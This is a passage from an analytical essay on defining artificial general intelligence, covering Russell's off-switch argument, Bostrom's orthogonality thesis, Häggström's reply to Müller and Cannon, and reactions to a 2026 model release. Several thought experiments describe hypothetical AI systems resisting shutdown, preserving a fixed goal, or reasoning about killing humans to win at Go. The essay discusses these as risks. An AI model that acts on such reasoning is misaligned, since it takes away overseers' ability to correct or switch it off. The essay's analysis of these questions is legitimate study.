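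His alternative, set out in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, is to build machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. Such a machine would start out unsure what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. This uncertainty gives it a reason to let a person switch it off, because it can treat a hand reaching for the switch as evidence that it is doing something wrong. A machine with the fixed goal of fetching coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off.

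This machine would need to understand what people value, and its aim would depend on their values. It would not need to share their tastes or beliefs. It could help a religious person keep a fast without believing in God or seeing any point in fasting. The technology entrepreneur Emmett Shear goes further, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?*, and thinks alignment will require AI systems that understand other minds and can genuinely care.

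Russell still calls an entity intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. He reserves "beneficial" for machines that achieve our objectives. He can therefore describe a machine as very intelligent but not at all beneficial, which is the situation that worries him. His proposal leaves a hard question about people who want incompatible things, or whose behaviour is a poor guide to what they want. For example, a smoker who buys cigarettes every day may sincerely wish that the machine would hide them.

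### The orthogonality thesis

The main argument against including values in the definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which he named in 2012. According to the thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a step towards something else. The name comes from geometry, where orthogonal axes are at right angles and a point's position on one doesn't limit its position on the other.

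As an argument about definitions, it goes like this:

1. Intelligence is roughly the ability to reason about means, or to find good ways of achieving a goal.
2. Any goal can be the object of such reasoning, including counting grains of sand or making paperclips.
3. So an agent with almost any goal could be as intelligent as we like.
4. So an agent could have general intelligence without having human values.
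5. A definition of AGI that required human values would wrongly exclude that agent.

The word "almost" allows for a few exceptions, such as an agent whose final goal is to become stupid. The thesis is also only about what is possible, so it does not imply that most AI systems will have strange goals. Bostrom points out that people may care about loyalty or reputation because they evolved as members of a social species, whereas an artificial mind need not care about either. Developers train language models on human writing and then on human judgements, however, so these models may well end up with more human-like values than an arbitrary machine would. But a definition has to cover possible systems as well as likely ones, so this argument only needs strange goals to be possible.

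The conclusion depends mainly on the first premise, and it doesn't follow if intelligence also includes choosing worthwhile goals. Bostrom says he uses "intelligence" in roughly the instrumental sense for his own purposes, and someone with a different concept of intelligence does not have to accept his usage.

Formal definitions also leave out human values. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the reward comes from the environment, and the agent doesn't choose what earns it. Refusing to do harm can even lower an agent's score. Suppose two environments each have a weight of 1/8. In one, an agent gets the full reward of 1 for feeding a simulated animal, and in the other it gets the same reward for starving it. An agent that always does whatever earns the reward scores 1/8 + 1/8 = 0.25. An agent that learns just as quickly but refuses to starve the animal scores 0.125, so it counts as less intelligent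 under this measure.

This shows that a definition can be clear and general without requiring good values. It cannot show that such a definition is right, because Legg and Hutter separated intelligence from values from the start. Critics can object that a measure leaves something out if compassion lowers an agent's intelligence score. Defenders can answer that the compassionate agent understands the situation perfectly well but wants something else, as seems true of many compassionate people who turn down a bribe.

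### Whether "dangerous AGI" would be a contradiction

A further, practical objection is that if an AGI must have good values by definition, anyone who warns about an AGI killing people because of its bad values is contradicting themselves. A system with the same abilities and bad values would still be just as dangerous, and people would need another name for it.

A definition that includes values could also make safety claims misleading. A company might demonstrate a system's abilities, announce that it has built AGI, and let the public infer that the system has good values. If the definition covers only abilities, the company has to provide separate evidence about values.

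The contradiction is less severe if the definition requires ordinary human values instead of perfect ones. People with ordinary values start wars, so an AGI with the same values could be very dangerous. Peng and colleagues seem to accept something like this, because they want an AGI to have human values but also call for independent systems to regulate its tasks and behaviour. That precaution would be unnecessary if meeting their definition guaranteed safety.

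### Whether general intelligence includes reflection on goals

Müller and Cannon, two philosophers at Eindhoven University of Technology, challenge the standard argument that AI could cause human extinction. That argument combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI would escape human control. They think each claim is true, but for a different sense of "intelligence". The claim about losing control concerns general intelligence, which covers everything people can do with their minds. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal.

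They argue that general intelligence includes the ability to reflect on goals. An adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win. She may also stop playing if something more important comes up. Someone who grew up wanting only to make paperclips could think about that ambition and give it up.

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. People who fear such a system suppose that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and even "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning", but would never think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon find this arbitrary because a system that can look beyond the board to consider electricity supplies and human psychology should also be able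 to consider whether winning matters.

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that a superintelligent system could reflect on its goals, since people can, but doubts that doing so would change them. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make paperclips considers whether it should protect ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. It will usually conclude that it can make more paperclips if it keeps its present goal.

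In exceptional cases, a machine built to maximize paperclips would agree to change its goal. Häggström imagines a more powerful machine that threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first machine makes protecting ecosystems its goal, and offers to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The first machine would agree, but only because this would lead to more paperclips.

Häggström also finds it ambiguous to say that some thoughts are not "accessible" to the Go machine. The machine could certainly consider the statement that killing everyone is bad, but whether it would accept the statement depends on what "bad" means. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the statement may be false, in which case an intelligent machine will reject it as it would any other false claim. If "bad" means "breaks the Ten Commandments", the machine can recognize that the statement is true without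 caring, and Häggström imagines it responding, "Yes, but so what, I care about winning Go games".

For moral reflection to change the machine's goal reliably, three further things would have to be true:

- Some moral truths hold regardless of what anyone wants.
- A sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
- An agent that knows them will be moved to act on them.

Philosophers dispute all three. Häggström is sceptical that they all hold but does not rule it out. He admits that his reply is slightly circular, because it assumes that a highly intelligent machine can have a stable final goal such as making paperclips, which is one of the things Müller and Cannon doubt. The assumption also fits people and language models less well than an imaginary machine, because neither has one clearly written goal against which to judge all the others. A person who reconsiders her career, for example,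 usually weighs several things she cares about and may change her mind about how important they are.

Müller and Cannon may well be right that general intelligence includes the ability to reflect on goals, and a test could cover that ability. But this would not require a system to share human values, because reflection might lead it to a morality that people would hate. Bostrom has considered the possibility that the true morality is to maximise pleasure. If so, a system that followed it might convert all available matter, including us, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. That system would have reflected on its goals and found the moral truth, but few people would say that it shared their values.

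A more general objection is that requiring good values adds nothing to an account of what intelligence is. If sufficiently intelligent systems always develop good values, a definition based on ability already covers them, and the requirement is redundant. If some don't, the requirement excludes systems that can do everything an AGI can do. The requirement may still describe what people should want from AI.

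### Four test cases

A condition for general intelligence should not exclude people who obviously have it. The table applies the four claims to four such people.

| Person | Understands what people value and believe | Has values of their own | Shares human values | Agrees with their society's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A brilliant scholar who rejects her society's beliefs | Yes | Yes | Depends on whose values count | No |
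| A capable fraudster without moral concern | Yes | Yes | Only partly | Possibly |
| A doctor in a society whose shared belief about disease is false | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| An adviser who works in two societies that disagree | Yes | Yes | Only where the societies agree | Not in both |

A scholar may reject her society's religion, politics and ideas about marriage. Whether or not she is right, nobody would infer from her dissent that she lacked general intelligence. People might say she does not share "human values" if they mean her neighbours' values, but she probably does share values that most people in history would recognise, such as concern for her children.

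A fraudster is a difficult case for the view that general intelligence requires human values. He can run a company, win people's trust and plan years ahead, and he understands what his victims care about well enough to exploit it. It would be strange to say that he lacks general intelligence because he feels no guilt. He arguably shares some human values, since he wants money, comfort and good health. But if that is enough, a machine that wanted resources and its own survival and cared nothing for people would also meet the requirement, which its supporters presumably don't intend.

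Suppose a doctor lives in a society where everyone believes that curses cause a common disease. She compares the households that fall ill and concludes that the cause is a contaminated well. If her conclusions had to agree with the shared belief, she would recommend a ritual and her patients would keep drinking the water. A machine under the same restriction would fail at medicine, which an AGI should be able to practise. It would also struggle to make discoveries like relativity, which contradicted what most physicists believed about time. A system could still speak tactfully about the truth without changing its conclusions.

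A supporter might weaken the condition to require only that an AGI's conclusions follow from the best evidence its society has. The doctor would then pass, because her neighbours could check the well themselves. But this condition is about good reasoning, which ability-based definitions already include.

The adviser's two societies might disagree about whether adult children should live near their parents. No system could be an AGI if it had to agree with both. If it had to agree only with the society it was working in, the same system could be an AGI in one society but not in the other. He and colleagues partly address this problem with a framework that allows agents to share values but rank them differently, as individualist and collectivist cultures do.

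Two people can both value career and family and still choose different jobs because they weight the two differently. Suppose a job in a distant city scores 9 for career and 3 for family, while a job near home scores 4 for career and 8 for family. Someone who gives career a weight of 0.7 and family 0.3 rates the distant job 7.2 and the nearer one 5.2. Someone with the weights reversed rates the distant job 4.8 and the nearer one 6.8. A good adviser could understand both rankings and give each client suitable advice, whatever the adviser would personally choose.

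The four cases count least against the condition that an AGI must understand human values, but even that condition can be too strict. A superb mathematician may be very bad at working out what other people want, yet few would deny that she has general intelligence. The cases are also consistent with the condition that an AGI must have values of its own, but only because every person in them has some. That condition is harder to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' oracle, which answers any question and never wants anything. People who think the oracle would be an AGI will reject the condition.

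## The value judgements of those who write the definitions

An oracle with no desires could count as AGI under many definitions, but those definitions would still contain their writers' value judgements. Every writer has to decide which abilities count, how much weight to give each one and which people a machine must match. People with different priorities will decide differently, and more evidence about the machine won't make them agree.

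### Intelligence as a thick concept

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that intelligence, like health and well-being, is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. "Cruel" is another example, since it means roughly that someone knowingly causes suffering and that this is wrong. Anyone who measures intelligence has to decide which behaviour is worth measuring. Even if "intelligence is what the tests test", as the psychologist Edwin Boring remarked in 1923, somebody has to choose the tests. Multiplying large numbers in one's head and calming a frightened child are both difficult, but no fact about either performance determines whether it belongs in an intelligence test.

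The claim that definitions contain value judgements has more force when the defined term is also praise. Calling a company's product generally intelligent compliments the company as well as classifying the product, whereas calling a particle an electron only classifies it. A plainer name, such as "system that passes these 40 tests", would remove most of the praise and probably most of the public interest. If any preference behind a definition were enough to make it value-laden, every scientific concept would be value-laden, including "electron", which physicists defined because they wanted to explain certain phenomena. The claim would then have no special bearing on AGI.

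Whether general intelligence deserves the praise is also debatable. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that nobody has shown that it helps species survive over evolutionary timescales. Horseshoe crabs have lasted for hundreds of millions of years without it, while our species is only about 300,000 years old. The paper distinguishes survival value from usefulness and moral worth, so general intelligence could reduce a species' chances of survival and still be worth having.

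### The choices in *Unsocial Intelligence*

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues compared existing definitions of AGI and human-level AI, and sorted them by the choices their authors had made. These are the main ones:

| Choice | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which achievements matter? | Economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Whatever people value, including things that are hard to price (Levels of AGI) |
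| Are physical tasks necessary? | Yes (Wozniak's coffee test) | No (Levels of AGI) |
| Does it matter how the system works? | Yes (Searle) | No, only results count (Levels of AGI) |
| Is generality necessary? | Yes (Goertzel) | No (Bostrom, for human-level AI) |
| Does the system work alone? | Yes (Chollet's tests) | No, intelligence depends on other people and the setting (Attard-Frost) |
| Does intelligence include judging goals? | No (Legg and Hutter) | Yes, an intelligent agent could refuse a worthless goal |
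| Must it be measurable? | Yes (Levels of AGI) | No (Bostrom, who also considers the combined intelligence of humanity) |
| Which abilities come first? | Language (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Logic and arithmetic (Marcus) |

They object that people often present these choices as technical, though they do not regard the choices themselves as mistakes. Morris and colleagues, for example, introduced the Levels of AGI as a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. But a good scale for one purpose may be a poor one for another. A system that was superb at breaking into computer networks and mediocre at everything else would belong near the bottom of a scale of general progress and near the top of a scale of risk. Anyone who wants a single scale has to decide which purpose matters more.

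Insisting on measurable criteria may also reflect a value judgement, though it looks neutral. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite sociologists who found that common measures help large institutions coordinate and automate their decisions, and that weaker groups sometimes resist by arguing that certain things can't be measured. People also adapt to a measure once it is in use, as universities do to rankings.

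Some items in the taxonomy depend less on values than the rest. Whether a machine needs humanlike processes to get humanlike results is a factual question, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge, and a definition shouldn't settle it in advance. They also criticise researchers who look for a machine version of the g factor by analysing which test scores rise together. One of their objections is that the scores could rise together for several reasons. Larger models might do better at everything because they had more training, without having any single general ability. People with opposite values could agree on this objection because it is about evidence.

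### Unpaid care and the well-educated adult

A reader can use their approach to check a definition by finding a choice in it, asking what justifies that choice, and seeing what would change if the author had chosen differently.

Suppose people in a small country do 60 million hours of paid work and 40 million hours of unpaid care each week, mostly for children and elderly parents. System A outperforms them on 36 million hours of the paid work and none of the care. System B outperforms them on 24 million hours of the paid work and 36 million hours of the care.

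| | Share of paid work | Share of paid work and care |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 60% | 36% |
| System B | 40% | 60% |

If AGI means outperforming people at most paid work, machine A qualifies and machine B does not. Counting unpaid care as well reverses this, although neither machine has changed. A defender of the narrower definition could say that paid work is easier to measure because it has prices and official statistics. That is a good practical reason, but it doesn't show that care requires less intelligence. Some people who value care might also want to leave it out. When companies treat a definition as a goal, engineers use it to decide what to automate, and a parent might want to exclude raising children because they consider it extremely valuable.

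Hendrycks and colleagues chose the well-educated adult as their standard. They give 10 of their 100 points to reading and writing and another 10 to mathematics. A farmer who never went to school would lose most of those 20 points, and her skill at judging soil, settling quarrels and bargaining would make up for few of them. The neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield, whom Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite, sees general intelligence in everyday activities such as finding one's way around a neighbourhood, negotiating at a market and bringing up children. If examiners moved the 20 points to these activities, language models would probably score lower, because they learn mostly from text.

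Burnell and colleagues justify a similar standard by saying that real tasks draw on schooling, which is true of filing a tax return but much less true of calming a quarrel. Hendrycks and colleagues' scale is for machines, so they are not saying that the farmer lacks general intelligence. They also state in their definition which people machines are compared with, so anyone who disagrees can see the choice and propose another.

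### Definitions by participation

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want more people to help choose the definition of artificial general intelligence. They observe that most definitions come from people with power over AI, while those whom AI is more likely to harm have little say. Part of their argument comes from the philosophy of science. The worse the consequences of wrongly accepting a claim, the more evidence we should demand, so we need better evidence that a mushroom is edible than that it is brown. Social values therefore affect how much evidence is enough. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues extend this to definitions and conclude that social values should help determine a definition that will have large social effects.

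Their examples of public involvement are elected representatives and citizens' assemblies, in which a small group of ordinary people debates an issue, rather than a referendum on every detail. They also doubt that it is enough for experts to be open about their choices. They note that developed countries supply 89% of the government reviews of the UN climate panel's summary for policymakers. A government without specialists in carbon accounting may be unable to tell how a different choice would have affected it, even when the experts disclose every step.

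An assembly could sensibly decide whether care should count, but its vote could not establish whether a machine is good at care. Assemblies in different countries would also choose differently. That is tolerable for laws, which already differ on matters such as the age of adulthood, but it would make it harder for researchers to compare results. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not offer a definition produced this way, so it is hard to judge how well one would work.

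### The case against AGI as a goal

In 2025 the three of them and 13 other researchers published a broader attack, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They describe six "traps", problems that AI research already had and that, in their view, talk of AGI makes worse:

- **False agreement.** People who share the word assume that they share a goal.
- **Bad science.** Researchers can't refute a vague claim. Some have called a model's ability to link objects with their visual context "imagination", without checking whether it resembles the human faculty.
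- **Hidden values.** Authors present social and political choices as purely technical. The paper's examples include universal intelligence.
- **Goals chosen by luck or incentives.** Neural networks owe part of their revival to the availability of chips that suited them. Researchers also chase top benchmark scores because these bring money and prestige.
- **Postponed decisions.** Calling a tool "general" lets its makers put off deciding what it is for and how to test it.
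- **Exclusion.** Affected communities, other academic disciplines and researchers without huge computing budgets have little influence on the goal.

They recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and include more communities and disciplines in choosing them.

They also consider the reply that better definitions could avoid the traps. They credit Morris and colleagues with avoiding the first one, and admit that they cannot rule out further improvements. But they think AGI appeals as a goal largely because it offers one unifying vision, which conflicts with their call for many specific goals. They add that the term now has so much cultural significance that even careful researchers will feed the hype by using it.

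Another reply is that a vague shared goal can still organise research. The Dartmouth proposal was vague about intelligence, yet it helped to found a field. The AGI conferences brought together people who disagreed about what AGI was. A shared goal can attract people and money while each group works on something specific, as "curing cancer" does for researchers who study different diseases. Companies that aim to build AGI have also built models that do many specific things well, including finding proofs and repairing software, which counts against the idea that the goal prevents useful work. It doesn't show that the same money spent on many separate goals would have achieved less.

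If the field must have one overarching goal, the paper proposes supporting and benefiting human beings. This is open to a similar complaint, because it is at least as vague as AGI and people disagree just as deeply about what benefits them. The paper illustrates its traps with examples but does not compare research that aims at AGI with research that doesn't, so its claim that AGI talk makes each problem worse is plausible but unproven.

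### Gebru and Torres on the roots of the goal

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres asked how AGI had become a dominant goal. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, also addresses this question. "TESCREAL" is Gebru and Torres's acronym for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, for instance, want to enhance people through technology, and longtermists give great weight to how our actions affect the distant future.

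In their 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI are rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, leading to systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. They also argue that talk of "safety" and of benefiting humanity helps the builders evade accountability. They conclude that researchers should work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols.

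In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label explains anything. *Against TESCREALISM* objects that a critic can discredit any view by placing it in a set with worse ones. Someone could attack an atheist in the same way, by listing killings by godless regimes. Several of the labels do fit the same people, including Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, so the set is not wholly arbitrary. But many people who work on AGI belong to none of these movements, and an overlap in membership doesn't show that everyone in a movement holds the same beliefs.

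A bad origin would not by itself discredit the goal either. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also helped develop the statistics of correlation, and nobody rejects correlation for that reason. The origin is still a good reason to check definitions for inherited assumptions, such as the idea that a single scale can rank all minds. Whether a particular definition contains such an assumption can be determined only by examining it.

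Gebru and Torres's engineering argument doesn't depend on this history. As *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* summarises it, engineers normally test a product under standard operating conditions, but a system meant to work in any environment has none. A developer could answer by listing the uses it has tested and restricting the system to those, which comes close to the defined tasks that Gebru and Torres recommend.

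### What researchers think of the goal

The largest recent source of evidence on this question is a survey of 475 people by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, for its report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). About 67% of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, 53% were in North America, and about a fifth were students.

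In a survey of AI researchers, 77% put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly, while 23% chose AGI, according to a forum post by Teun van der Weij. He takes this as a sign that researchers do not agree on AGI as the primary goal. That seems right, though a researcher could want AGI and still put an acceptable level of risk first. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that, in the same survey, 70% opposed halting research until safety mechanisms were in place, and 82% thought that AGI developed by private companies should be under public control.

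In the most widely reported result, 76% of respondents thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. That opinion is about how to achieve AGI, and it predates the advances of the past year and a half.

Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robots and other embodied AI. If the share for AGI was in that range, the figures represent about 150 to 260 people, who were presumably more interested in AGI than the rest. Hype may also have influenced what respondents work on. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reports that 90% of those who answered questions about public perceptions thought a mismatch between those perceptions and reality was hindering research, and 74% of these said hype was driving the direction of research.

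In another survey, reported by Tech Brew (2025), respondents who believed that AGI was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development. It isn't clear from the survey whether the belief leads to the preference or the other way round. Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI panel and works at IBM, objects to the goal "if AGI implies replacement", and says in Brodsky's *Beyond big models* that AI should augment human intelligence instead.

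### Who gains from a low or a high bar

In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, Mitchell (2024) points out that the biggest technology companies and entire governments are making important decisions based on what they think AGI will entail. Whoever sets the definition determines when people can say that AGI has arrived. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, this can change what companies are worth and hasten or delay regulation.

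Laboratories can gain from either a low or a high bar for AGI. A low bar would have let OpenAI end some of Microsoft's rights sooner under the former AGI clause in their contract. But with a low bar, OpenAI's charter promise to help a rival that is close to AGI would also apply sooner. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that OpenAI's chief executive has questioned the usefulness of the term while the company raises money on the promise of AGI. These positions are compatible, since someone can think the term is too vague and still believe in the product.

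**Investors** also have mixed interests. Microsoft stood to keep its rights for longer if the bar for AGI was high. A shareholder with no such contract might gain from a low bar if an announcement of AGI raised the share price, but might lose if it also brought expensive rules. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) says that industry and venture capital favour definitions whose results show a clear return on investment. The reported $100 billion profit threshold fits this description, but universal intelligence and skill-acquisition efficiency do not.

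Critics of the industry can use a high bar for AGI to argue that companies are overselling their products, or a low bar to argue that powerful systems are already here and need controlling. AAAI's report describes a concern that companies stress extreme dangers to make their work look important and to distract from present harms. It also raises the question of whether a company benefits from the idea that its technology will end humanity.

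Regulators who attach a rule to AGI would cover more systems, and sooner, if they set a low bar for what counts as AGI. A high bar would spare companies some costs but might leave dangerous systems outside the rule. Regulators could avoid this choice by regulating particular abilities, such as designing pathogens, without using the term.

A definition can be sound even if its writer stands to gain from it. A car maker may design an excellent crash test, but buyers will still want someone else to run it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* therefore proposes asking who wrote a definition, who benefits from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check, and who may revise it. By these standards, the October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft did well on certification because it provided for an independent panel, but badly on outside checking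 because its definition was secret.

### Whether value judgements defeat a definition

Where doctors set the threshold for high blood pressure depends on how they weigh the risk of a stroke against the cost and side effects of treatment. Setting it is partly a value judgement, but whether a patient's reading is above it is a matter of fact. Definitions of AGI can work the same way. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* admits that its term "True Intelligence" is evaluative, but maintains that its five conditions for a system's architecture are not. That distinction is reasonable when applying the conditions, but choosing those five and calling them true intelligence was still a judgement about what matters.

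The philosopher W. B. Gallie called concepts such as art and democracy "essentially contested" because they both describe and appraise, so competent people go on disagreeing about them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that AGI is similar enough to these concepts that better machines alone will not end the dispute over its meaning. Once someone has stated which definition they are using, evidence can still settle whether a system meets it. The paper tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, it finds that the claim holds under definitions based on performance, fails under those based on human mental tests or efficient learning, and remains undecided under economic ones until someone measures how much labour the systems replace. One author chose the definitions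 and did all the scoring, so other people might get different results.

A definition can fail when the value judgement behind it conflicts with its purpose. Counting paid work is a reasonable way to study the labour market, but a government that used it to decide whether machines could look after the elderly at home would be measuring the wrong thing. In most other cases, the author should state the value judgement and show how a different one would change the verdict. That is enough for a research paper, because readers who disagree can use another definition. People subject to a law or public standard can't, so the case for giving them a say in the definition is much stronger.

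## The definitions applied to the same cases, and the dispute of September 2026

People who want different things from a definition can still agree on what it implies in a particular case. The table applies seven definitions to a chess engine, GPT-4 (a language model from 2023), a ten-year-old child, an adult who cannot form new memories, and the strongest public AI agents of late 2026. An asterisk marks a verdict that depends on an unsettled threshold or counting rule.

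| Definition | Chess engine | GPT-4 | Ten-year-old | Adult who cannot form new memories | Agents of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended breadth (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | No: only plays chess | Yes: can attempt almost anything in words | Yes: can attempt most everyday tasks | Yes: still talks, plans and reasons | Yes: broader than GPT-4 |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | No: fails in nearly every environment | Unsettled*: broad, but no pass mark exists | Unsettled*: learns widely, but no pass mark exists | Unsettled*: learns, then forgets | Unsettled*: very broad, but no pass mark exists |
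| "Competent" on the Levels of AGI | No: one task | No: rated "Emerging" | No: below skilled adults at most tasks | No: no individual matches skilled adults at most tasks | Unsettled*: depends on what share of tasks is "most" |
| 100% on the Hendrycks score | No: almost no points | No: 27% | No: has not had an adult's schooling | No: at most 90% | Probably not*: depends on whether saved notes count as memory |
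| OpenAI's charter | No: one game | No: needs constant direction | No: cannot do most jobs | No: loses track of most jobs overnight | Unsettled*: depends on how physical work counts |
| ARC Prize's definition | No: learns no new skills | No: poor at unfamiliar puzzles | Probably*: learns widely, though not always at an adult's pace | Unsettled*: some new skills last, new facts do not | Unsettled*: efficient in simple games, little evidence on skills that take years |
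| The Tong test | No: has no values | No: waits for instructions | Yes: sets her own tasks | Yes: keeps his values and sets his own tasks | Unsettled*: depends on whether trained conduct counts as having values |

### Where the verdicts differ

Nobody would call a healthy ten-year-old narrow, yet she falls short on the Levels of AGI, the Hendrycks score and OpenAI's charter because all three compare what she can do today with what adults can do. A defender can reply that these standards are meant only for machines. But the same problem would arise for a machine that understood the world as well as a ten-year-old and learned just as quickly. By these definitions, it would not be AGI when first switched on, but it might be ten years later, with no change to its design. Anyone who thinks the machine had already reached the important milestone on the first day will prefer ARC Prize's definition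 or the Tong test.

The adult who cannot form new memories shares a weakness with AI agents. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form most new memories after brain surgery in 1953. He could still hold a conversation, and he got better at tracing a star in a mirror from day to day, although he did not remember practising. On the scale by Hendrycks and colleagues, someone like him would lose the ten points for long-term storage, as GPT-5 did.

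A notebook would help such a person, much as a harness that saves notes helps an agent. Hendrycks and colleagues regard saved notes as a workaround. But Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, says in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that whether memories sit inside the model or in a scratchpad is a detail, as long as the system can learn from its user and adapt.

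Part of this disagreement is factual. Examiners could give an agent and a person the same job for three months and compare how much each improves. If notes worked as well as memory, it would be hard to explain why they shouldn't count. The evidence from Astra's games is less encouraging, since Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* points out that what the model learned disappeared at the end of the run.

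The definitions divide differently over GPT-4. Agüera y Arcas told Musser, "We got AGI when we started to have language." He thinks language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity, because predicting the next word of any text takes knowledge of the world as well as grammar. People are different, since some who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics or compose music. On this view, the announcements of September 2026 were about three years late. The view is consistent, but it does little to explain what changed between GPT-4 and the agents of 2026, because it puts them in the same category.

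### Brockman and Huang

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman told reporters that people might eventually see the model as the arrival of AGI, and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he said "I think we're there" but left readers to decide whether Astra qualified.

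It is hard to say which definition he had in mind. OpenAI has described AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work and as systems "generally smarter than humans". Brockman told Stratechery that he wanted a system that learns and adapts to its user's needs. At the briefing, a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report that Siegler quotes.

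He also told Stratechery that people at OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI. He now expected the previous model, Astra or the next one to cross "most people's AGI threshold". That is a prediction about how people will use the term, and it could come true even if their thresholds differed widely.

His factual case rests largely on computer use. Until recently, developers had to write a separate connector for each program a model was to operate, and many programs had no way to attach one. A model that works from the screen with a keyboard and mouse can, in principle, use any software that a person can. This makes it more general under any definition based on how many tasks a system can do, and people can measure how reliably it uses the software.

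On 6 September Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He was replying to Chase Lochmiller, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Lochmiller's company, Crusoe, built OpenAI's data centre there. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and Huang promised in his post that 400,000 more Nvidia chips would soon be running.

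Huang gave no definition, and Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, points out that the post did not mention the one he had accepted in March, an AI that can create a billion-dollar company. The analyst Gil Luria told her that Astra could build such a company in theory, but that this would remain "a hypothetical" until somebody did it. On an earnings call shortly before Astra's release, Huang had called the milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks (TechSpot, 2026). General intelligence "for certain tasks" is difficult to distinguish from narrow AI. Nobody knows what would make Huang's September statement false, so the dispute is about the meaning of the term.

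On the same Sunday, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay that urged extreme caution and predicted that voluntary slowdowns would become common. The two men's statements are compatible, because someone who believes that AGI has arrived may have more reason to want a slowdown, but The Next Web presents them as interpreting the same model in opposite ways.

Roytburg also looked at the financial markets. Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the first trading day after Huang's post, while shares in some companies that depend heavily on OpenAI rose. The economist Basil Halperin told her that share prices are a poor signal because they also reflect competition and risk. He prefers real interest rates, which are adjusted for inflation. By his rule of thumb, real rates should rise by about one point for each percentage point of extra growth that people expect, so a credible prospect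 of 5% extra growth should be easy to see in real rates. They have risen by three to four points since 2021, and he attributes some of this to spending on AI. But he cites a study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi which found that long-term US Treasury yields fell by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases.

These figures are evidence of what investors expect AI to do to the economy. They are relevant to whether AI will be transformative, but barely relevant to whether Astra can match a well-educated adult.

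### Marcus and the ten tasks

Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". His objection is about definitions, and it seems correct, because no evidence can support a claim until someone has said what it means.

A post in *On Progress Toward AGI*, a forum thread started by gleem, quotes Marcus's first reaction to Astra, which he called very tentative. He wrote that multiple reports suggested a genuine advance, but that he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also wanted to know whether Astra could make progress on ten tasks from a bet he had made with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, shortly after Brundage left OpenAI. As far as Marcus knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them.

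Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published the bet on 30 December 2024. They sorted the tasks into three levels of human ability, apparently in this order:

| Level | Task |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | 1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers and answer questions about it |
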